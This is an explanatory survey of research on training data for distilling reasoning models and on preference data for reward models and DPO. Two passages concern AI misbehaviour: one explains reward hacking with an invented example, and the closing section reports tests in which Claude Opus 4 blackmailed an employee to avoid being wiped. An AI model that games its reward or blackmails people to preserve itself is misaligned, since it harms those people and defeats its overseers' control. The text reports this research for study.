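A comparison of three teachers with one student can't show whether QwQ-32B is a good teacher in general or merely suited that student. Yang, Lai and colleagues tested 11 teachers with five students in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026). Every teacher answered the same 5,000 math problems, and the team repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows seven of the teachers and three of the students, with average scores on four math tests.

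| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

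DeepSeek-R1 was nearly the best teacher for the largest student but a mediocre one for the smallest. The smallest student scored almost 5 points higher when it learned from Qwen-3-8B instead. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was a poor teacher for all the students despite its own high score. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, one of the weakest teacher models, also produced the weakest students.

The team measured how well various properties of a teacher or its traces predicted the ranking of the trained students, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The teacher's own score had a correlation of 0.23 on average, and its number of parameters 0.01. The correlation was 0.33 for the share of correct answers and 0.52 for a language model's rating of the traces' quality, so judged quality predicted the ranking better than the teacher's ability did.

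### Unfamiliar, but not too unfamiliar

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the traces to which the student assigns the highest probability favours text from which it has little left to learn. For one 7-billion-parameter student, the best traces had an average loss of 0.65. It learned less from traces with a loss of 0.55 and much less from traces with a loss of 1.36.

They proposed a measure that also uses each token's rank, its place when the student's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least probable. For a trace $x$ with tokens $t_k$, the rank-surprisal ratio is

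$$\mathrm{RSR}(x)=\frac{\sum_k \min(\mathrm{rank}(t_k),\,100)}{\sum_k -\log P_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})}$$

A lower ratio is better. The denominator is large when the student gives the tokens low probabilities, which means it has something to learn. The numerator is small when those tokens are still among the student's top candidates. Three invented tokens show how this works.

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
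|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's usual choice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| A less usual but plausible choice | 0.1 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| A choice foreign to the student | 0.0001 | 900, counted as 100 | 9.21 | 10.86 |

The correlation between this ratio and the students' results averaged 0.86, but that figure depends on the details of the formula. Capping the ranks at 50 instead of 100 lowers it to 0.70. The researchers also have no theory that explains the ratio.

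A stronger test used the ratio to choose data for training new students. For each problem, the team picked one of 33 available traces. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 70.2 with random picks, 73.4 with picks by judged quality, and 78.6 with picks by the ratio, slightly above its result with the best single teacher. The ratio gave the highest score of the methods compared for all five students. It also worked for choosing teachers from a sample of only 200 traces from each of six teachers. Students of the teachers chosen this way averaged 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the best possible choices and 45.7 for always choosing the largest teachers. All of these tests were on mathematics, with the same problems and teachers as before.

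### Learning from wrong answers

If students learned mainly the content of a demonstration, wrong demonstrations should teach them almost nothing. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter student in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They trained it on 4,618 correct traces, on the same number of traces with wrong answers, and on versions of the correct traces they had damaged in various ways. They averaged its scores over four math tests.

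| Training traces | Average |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |

Most of the gap between the students trained on correct and wrong answers comes from AIME 2024, a 30-question competition exam on which they differed by only three questions. Shuffling has a larger effect, which appears on all four tests. The student therefore seems to learn how one step leads to the next more than whether each calculation is right, although replacing every digit destroyed its ability.

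*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. A teacher attempted 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the math accuracy of students trained only on the correct ones.

The students improved even on problems they had seen answered wrongly. One 4-billion-parameter student solved 13.1% of these problems before training, 34.6% after training on wrong traces, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. A student that mostly memorised answers would have repeated the wrong ones. In another experiment, students trained only on problems they could already solve gained about as much as students trained on a random selection. Yu and colleagues conclude that a trace mainly teaches a student to organise what it already knows into long,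 connected reasoning. This is close to LIMA's hypothesis, but concerns habits of reasoning instead of style.

Correctness filters can also remove valuable problems, because teachers fail most often on the hard ones. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME exam after training on 1,000 unfiltered traces, and 43.3% after training on only the 421 traces with correct answers. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, which may explain much of the gain. But the filter also removed a disproportionate share of the long attempts at difficult problems.

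A wrong final answer doesn't mean all the reasoning is bad. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten reasoning traces with wrong answers from one teacher and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one, the teacher counted some course combinations twice and reached the right total by luck. An expert who read the steps would rank many of these traces differently from a program that checks only the answer.

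The same researchers found that errors do harm once they are serious enough. They trained a 2-billion-parameter student model on several versions of MATH, a dataset of competition problems.

| Solutions used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by people | 17% |
| Written by a model, correct answers | 23% |
| Written by a model, wrong answers | 19% |
| Written by a model, a quarter deliberately flawed throughout | 18% |
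| Written by a model, all deliberately flawed throughout | 8% |

The flawed solutions contained made-up formulas and false lemmas. The student assigned them about the same probability as the good model-written solutions, but their familiar wording didn't make up for the worthless reasoning. Correctness also mattered a great deal in Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach an exact target. The same student reached 36% after training on correct traces, compared with 16% after training on wrong ones.

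Other experiments seem to contradict the finding that the order and connection of steps matter. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025), models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between problems still solved 82% of problems like those in their training data, but never wrote a valid trace. Valmeekam's models learned a narrow task from scratch, whereas the student in the shuffling experiment could already reason, so training could damage that ability. A developer who wants people to be able to check a model's working also needs more than accurate answers.

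### The steps an expert leaves out

A mathematician who publishes a proof usually leaves out the failed attempts. The closest match in the experiment by Li and colleagues is the version that deleted all the exploratory reasoning but kept the final solution and its step-by-step explanation. Training on this version left the student 7 points worse than no training at all. The researchers conclude that a student needs examples of noticing mistakes, abandoning dead ends and checking results. The deleted text came from a model, so this is only indirect evidence about human experts. The student may also have done worse because the training taught it to skip working that it would otherwise have written.

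The wording of human solutions can also make them hard to learn from. Chandra and colleagues had a larger model paraphrase the human solutions to the MATH problems, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 30% when trained on the original solutions, 37% when trained on the paraphrases, and 34% when trained on correct solutions that the larger model had written itself. The experts' content was therefore useful, but this student learned more from it when a model had reworded it. The researchers attribute the gain to the paraphrases being closer to what the student would write. However, the paraphrases' perplexity was only slightly lower than the originals' (3.87 versus 4.00), so something else about the wording may have helped.

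### How much unfamiliar text a student can use

Small differences in style can add up over a long trace. During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but when it later solves a problem, it has to continue from its own. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that if the two styles differ, small deviations accumulate until the student is in a situation it never saw in training. As a simplified example, suppose a solution has 200 steps and the student can't recover once it goes astray. If it has a 99.9% chance of staying on course at each step, it finishes 82% of the time. At 99%, it finishes only 13% of the time.

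The usual training loss, $-\log p$ for a token with probability $p$, also gives improbable tokens extra weight. Its gradient is $1/p$ times that of the simpler loss $-p$, or 100 times as large for a token with a probability of 1%. Yu and colleagues found that the simpler loss worked better on short solutions, averaging 426 tokens, but the usual loss worked better on long traces, averaging 9,062. Their explanation is that improbable tokens are mostly noise in short solutions, while in long traces they often mark a change of direction, with words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

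Whether a student can learn from improbable text depends on the student's capacity and how long it trains. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) had two teachers answer each of 12,000 math problems. Some students trained on the response to which they had assigned the highest probability, and others on the one to which they had assigned the lowest. The results below are averages of each student's best scores on the paper's ten tests.

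| Student's parameters | Probable, one pass | Improbable, one pass | Probable, five passes | Improbable, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 21.8 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| 3 billion | 29.7 | 18.7 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| 4 billion | 44.1 | 35.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| 7 billion | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 8 billion | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one pass over the data, every student did better when trained on probable responses. After five passes, the two largest did slightly better with improbable ones. The smallest students often repeated the question or got stuck in a loop.

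The lead for the largest students is only 1 to 1.5 points. The researchers took the best of 20 checkpoints separately on each test, which makes such small differences less reliable. The 7-billion-parameter student was also a specialised math model, so size wasn't the only thing that varied. Still, the gap narrows steadily with size, so experiments with very small students may exaggerate how badly a strong teacher's style suits a large student.

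### Facts the student doesn't know

An expert may also teach true facts that the student never learned in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the effect of fine-tuning a model on such facts. They asked a Google model each factual question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how often it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on facts from one category at a time and tested each copy on new questions.

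| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, stopping early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The most useful facts were those the model already answered correctly some of the time. All the answers in the training data were correct, so an expert checking them for accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one category of facts to another.

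The model learned unknown facts slowly, and they did most of their damage once it had learned them. After 50 passes over unknown facts, its accuracy on questions that it had originally always answered correctly was only 56%. The researchers used this sort of loss as a sign of fabrication, because the model was now giving false answers where it had known the true ones. Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, they found that accuracy closely followed

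$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

where $K$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and $U$ is the same for unknown facts. Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. Once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, its predicted accuracy is 40.6%. Learning the unknown ones as well lowers this to 36.4%. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, and so does removing the unknown facts.

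Later work suggests why this happens. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training data. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A specialist who confidently answers obscure questions may therefore teach the model to answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

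### When the stronger teacher wins

Good evidence also supports choosing the stronger teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared two teachers with 8 billion parameters each, only one of which was a reasoning model. On summaries, the reasoning model's students scored 75.1. The other teacher's students scored 56.9, no better than a student with no training. The gap between the students was almost as large as the gap between their teachers.

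Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, question the methods behind earlier findings that strong teachers suit small students badly. One influential study kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which isolates the effect of the teachers' style but discards the extra correct examples that a stronger teacher provides. When they reran that study's math experiments, most students also did worse after distillation than before it, so the original comparison had mostly shown which teacher did less damage.

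The team then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and trained the students on every example that each teacher got right. When they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, but on eight of those there were signs that the smaller teacher suited the smallest students better. When they compared a teacher that writes short traces with one that writes long traces, they found such signs on only two of ten tasks. On the tasks where the teachers' own scores differed most, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better.

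That advantage came mostly from the number of correct examples. On two tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, and its advantage largely disappeared when the team restricted both teachers to the same problems. Most of these results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) also found that, across 11 teachers, the number of explanations that survived filtering had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the student's score, though that number was confounded with which teacher wrote them.

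Much of the disagreement about strong teachers therefore comes from how many examples each teacher may contribute. Guha and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used the same number from every teacher, so a stronger teacher did not contribute more examples by solving more problems. Their results apply to a developer limited to a fixed number of traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues studied the case where a developer has a fixed set of problems and keeps only correct answers. The student's starting point matters too. Yang's team trained base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned, whereas the students that got worse at mathematics had already learned to follow instructions and had more ability to lose.

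Differences in quantity can't explain everything. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same 1.89 million queries from three teachers, having each teacher retry until its answer passed an automatic check. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter student on each teacher's answers.

| Teacher | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Mean perplexity of its answers |
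|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 65.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 62.2 | 93.9 | 59.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.8 | 95.8 | 57.0 | 2.9 |

With the same questions and equally strict checking, the students' scores differed by almost 20 points on one exam. The best teacher was AM-Thinking-v1, the team's own 32-billion-parameter model, which is much smaller than the other two. Its answers had the lowest perplexity, which fits the idea that familiar text is easier to learn from. But of the other two teachers, the one with lower perplexity produced the weaker student on both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The team measured perplexity with a separate 32-billion-parameter model, so it may not reflect what the student found improbable. AM-Thinking-v1 also wrote more very short and very long answers than the others, and its student learned to write briefly on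 easy problems and at length on hard ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this variation in length from that of familiar wording.

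## What makes a preference comparison worth training on?

The preferred response in a preference pair only has to be better than the rejected one, while a demonstration has to be worth imitating. People checking preference data usually ask whether the preferred response is good and whether the label is right. The quality of the preferred response matters less than one might expect, but wrong labels can do real damage.

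### How a comparison changes a model

A reward model scores responses much as *QuRating* rated texts, so the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it learns its scores $r(x,y)$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

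The reinforcement learning that follows usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, takes a response's score from the language model itself. The score is high if the model now finds the response more probable than a frozen copy of the starting model does:

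$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from it. Putting these scores into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

For one pair, the gradient is

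$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The term in brackets raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma$ in front weights that term according to how the model already ranks the pair.

| Model's current ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the label by a margin of 3 | 0.047 |
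| Scores both responses the same | 0.500 |
| Disagrees with the label by 1 | 0.731 |
| Disagrees with the label by 3 | 0.953 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 1 therefore counts about fifteen times as much as a pair it already ranks correctly by 3. This is sensible when the labels are right, since the model has little left to learn from the second pair. But if an annotator marks the wrong response as better in the second pair, the margin becomes -3, the weight rises to 0.953, and the training step pushes the model toward the worse response. If the gradients are otherwise alike, it takes about twenty correctly labelled pairs with a margin of 3 to cancel that step. The same weight applies when training a reward model, with the reward model's own scores in place of $\hat r$.

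### Learning from the difference

The bracket in the gradient contains only a difference between the two responses. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so any opening words the responses share cancel exactly. Two clumsy answers about a medicine, only one of which asks about allergies, can therefore be more useful for training than two excellent answers that say nearly the same thing.

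In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first tested preference pairs that differed in the number of bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters initially averaged 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO training to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. These pairs trained the model to use more headings but set no upper limit. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1.

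The effect also appeared with ordinary measures of ability. UltraFeedback is a public dataset of AI responses to varied prompts, with GPT-4's ratings. Geng and colleagues kept only the responses from models weaker than the 3-billion-parameter Llama and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair lowered the model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

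Geng and colleagues ran their largest test on Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. For the recipe's original preference data, large models wrote several responses to each of 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but they had one small model write all the preferred responses and an even smaller one write all the rejected ones, without having any of the responses judged. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

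| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the preferred responses in the Tülu 3 data at 4.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 for those from Qwen 3B, but choosing the Tülu 3 data for its higher quality would have brought no benefit. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from the two Qwen models, about a fifth of its labels differed from the originals, yet training on them gave a slightly lower score (62.9) than training on the original labels. So wrong labels can be fairly common without doing much harm, as long as they don't all bias the model in the same direction.

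The size of the difference in quality between the two responses mattered more. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen models in every possible way. Scores after training rose with the average gap between the two responses in GPT-4o's ratings, up to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, while the rejected ones came from the 32-billion version in one and the 14-billion version in the other. Training lowered the probability the model gave to both the preferred and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected responses that were far better than its own.

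They also proved, for a simple classifier, that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. The classifier sorts points into two classes with accuracy $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between its direction and the correct one. Here is an invented example with three coordinates, in which "training" just means adding one direction to another.

| | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
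| Correct rule | (1, 0, 0) | 100% |
| Student | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 79.5% |
| Better teacher | (0.5, 0, 0.87) | 66.7% |
| Worse teacher | (0.2, 0, 0.98) | 56.4% |
| Student plus better teacher | (1.3, 0.6, 0.87) | 78.3% |
| Student plus the difference between the teachers | (1.1, 0.6, −0.11) | 83.9% |

A student that imitates the better teacher also copies its large error in the third coordinate. Subtracting the worse teacher removes most of that error and leaves an update in the correct direction. Real teachers' errors may not match this closely. The proof relies instead on having many dimensions, where the teachers' errors rarely align with the student's own. It also requires training to stop before the student learns too many of those errors.

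### Pairs the model can't learn from

A real difference between two responses is no use for training if the model can't learn to recognise it. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how hard each pair was to learn. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and computed its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this with different splits and averaged the results. A high loss means the model still ranks a pair wrongly after learning from thousands of similar ones.

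Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all did better when trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two of the models beat GPT-4 Turbo, according to an automatic judge that corrects for length.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| DPO on the easier half | 27.1 | 24.9 |

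The harmful pairs were largely the ones that DPO weights most, since loss and weight both rise as the model's ranking of a pair gets worse. A large gradient therefore shows only that a pair will change the model a lot.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs were too subtle for the models, and that wrong labels were not the main problem. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, the results didn't improve. This means most of those labels weren't wrong, but if many of the pairs were close to ties, flipping them would only have exchanged one set of arbitrary labels for another. Models of different sizes provide better evidence for their explanation. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, and larger models shouldn't benefit more from arbitrary labels.

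The result seems to conflict with the image experiments by Mindermann and colleagues, in which choosing the examples with the lowest reference loss did worse than random selection. But Gao and colleagues kept half of their data and went through it only once, while Mindermann's team trained on a tenth of each batch, so Gao's models may still have had more to learn from the easy pairs. Gao's team also found that keeping too few pairs hurt performance. Their method tends to produce longer responses, and they tested it only with DPO.

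### When annotators disagree

Close pairs are also the ones people disagree on. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from a dataset of summaries. In one, annotators split 11 to 11 between two ways of asking where to go on a road trip. In the other, all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. If a dataset records just one vote per pair, the two labels look equally reliable.

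Annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that their preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one human-labelled dataset and 24% in another. People sometimes change their own judgments too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the team used only "much better" pairs for its tests.

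Even so, keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees isn't clearly the best policy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots designed to be engaging, compared reward models trained on unanimous labels with others trained on less certain ones. It concluded that labels with lower agreement could still guide training, because a model can find a pattern in many noisy judgments, but that factual tasks might need stricter agreement. Unanimous labels are more likely to be right, but a trained model often ranks those pairs correctly already and so has little to learn from them.

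### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as people do. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a language model extremely slowly. This happens when reward variance is low, meaning the reward model gives almost the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write.

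Suppose a language model answers a prompt with one of three responses, each with probability one third. People consider the first bad, the second fair and the third good. In reinforcement learning, the push to make each response more or less likely is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

| Response | Reward from model A | Push | Reward from model B | Push |
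|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.50 | −0.003 | 0.1 | −0.167 |
| Fair | 0.51 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.100 |
| Good | 0.52 | +0.003 | 0.8 | +0.067 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model B gets one pair wrong by ranking the fair response above the good one, but it pushes the language model away from the bad response fifty times as hard as A does, and towards the good response twenty times as hard. With enough training, B's mistake would lead the language model to prefer the fair response to the good one. This is reward hacking, in which a model's score rises while the quality that people wanted falls.

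Multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so if the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The gradient and the higher derivatives shrink along with the variance, so the gradient cannot recover quickly.

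In the main experiment, the researchers used an existing reward model as the true measure of quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several other reward models. Some of those reward models had learned from pairs of responses that the language model itself had written, and others from UltraFeedback pairs that other models had written.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
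|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True measure | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True measure with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version led to much slower improvement than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even improved true quality faster than training on the true measure. After one pass, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, including the squeezed one, which the team designed to separate variance from accuracy.

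Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where inaccurate reward models led to reward hacking. It is all that matters when a developer generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, because only the ranking counts. In another experiment, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model. The table suggests collecting comparisons between responses that the model in training would write. A reward model trained on those pairs did worse on a standard test set, but it was more accurate and separated responses more widely on the kind of responses it would be used to score.

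### What the labels reward in practice

Even consistent labels can teach a model something nobody intended. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for two common biases, towards long responses and towards responses that flatter or agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, flipped labels in 6.6% of them to favour long responses, and trained a reward model on them. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's loss on a separate set of pairs in which the preferred response was both helpful and short.

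A randomly chosen flipped pair had a more harmful influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time. In a similar test for flattery, the figure was 71%. The figure for other scoring methods was about 60%. The team also applied the method to the original labels and had people review the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence. The reviewers judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. Another 38 had correct labels and 15 were ties, so flipping all 100 would have introduced almost as many errors as it removed. The method works better for choosing which pairs a person should recheck.

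Min and colleagues had to know which bias they were looking for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets without choosing a bias in advance. They trained a small network to break down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

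| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by users of a public website | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit comments | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

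On LMArena, the refused requests were often for harmful content, and users usually voted for the response that provided it. The annotators' politics probably don't explain the result for sustainability, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The topic was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers where it is relevant. An expert who read the pairs one by one might agree with every label and never notice the pattern.

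The features also show which preferences a dataset can measure. Annotators for Community Alignment and for another dataset, PRISM, were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, the two responses in a pair differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model was instructed to offer answers with diverse values, they differed in content. If both responses in every pair take the same view of an issue, no annotator, however expert, can express a preference between views on it.

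These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. The features also recovered only about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn from the labels. Still, the team used them to correct data, reversing the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the feature for refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its results on other tests didn't measurably change.

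### The case for careful labels

The LMArena result suggests that correcting labels can matter a great deal when the mistakes all point the same way. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for expert care, blaming poor data for the weaknesses of open reward models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Human annotators checked a small part of them under strict rules, which required them to search the web to check factual claims and to run any code. Language models labelled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the team kept 26 million pairs.

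One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven tests. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison scored 73.8 with 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report that both the amount of data and the careful checking contributed to the gain. They also used the current reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to label. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each human-checked pair the model ranked wrongly, but only one for each pair it ranked correctly with 90% confidence.

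So Liu and colleagues sought out the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues threw away. Hard pairs may be useful once someone has verified their labels. They may also suit reward models better than DPO, but neither team's experiments settle the question.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) relied more directly on expertise. They collected about 40,000 pairs, requiring judges to have relevant degrees for scientific questions and work experience in software for code. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a reward model ranks responses. Wang and colleagues reported an improvement of about 10 points over earlier reward models, but it looks smaller in the comparison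 by Liu and colleagues, where an earlier open model scored 75.4% and 70.2% on the same tests. The new dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so the gain can't all be credited to specialists.

Both teams mainly report accuracy on test pairs, which is only part of what makes a reward model useful for training another model. Liu and colleagues found that raising the score on RewardBench, a popular test, from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on other tests.

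Expert labels may be more useful as a target than as training data. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert who labelled 8,218, and who weighed qualities such as correctness and length differently. They used influence functions to find which of the non-expert's labels moved the reward model towards the expert's judgments and which moved it away, then adjusted the non-expert's priorities accordingly. Agreement between the two labellers rose by 15.8%, and about 50 expert labels were enough for the method to work. The simulation assumed that both labellers would rate each quality identically, and real annotators might not change their habits so readily.

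## Which demonstrations teach a model to act on its values?

A developer who wants a model to be honest can't write an example for every situation in which lying might help it. The examples therefore have to produce good behaviour out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training data by this standard on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The demonstrations in their first comparisons all showed correct conduct, yet some were far more useful than others.

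### The tests and the models

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas where wrongdoing would help them reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. In one, an AI agent with access to company email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research by Kutasov's team.

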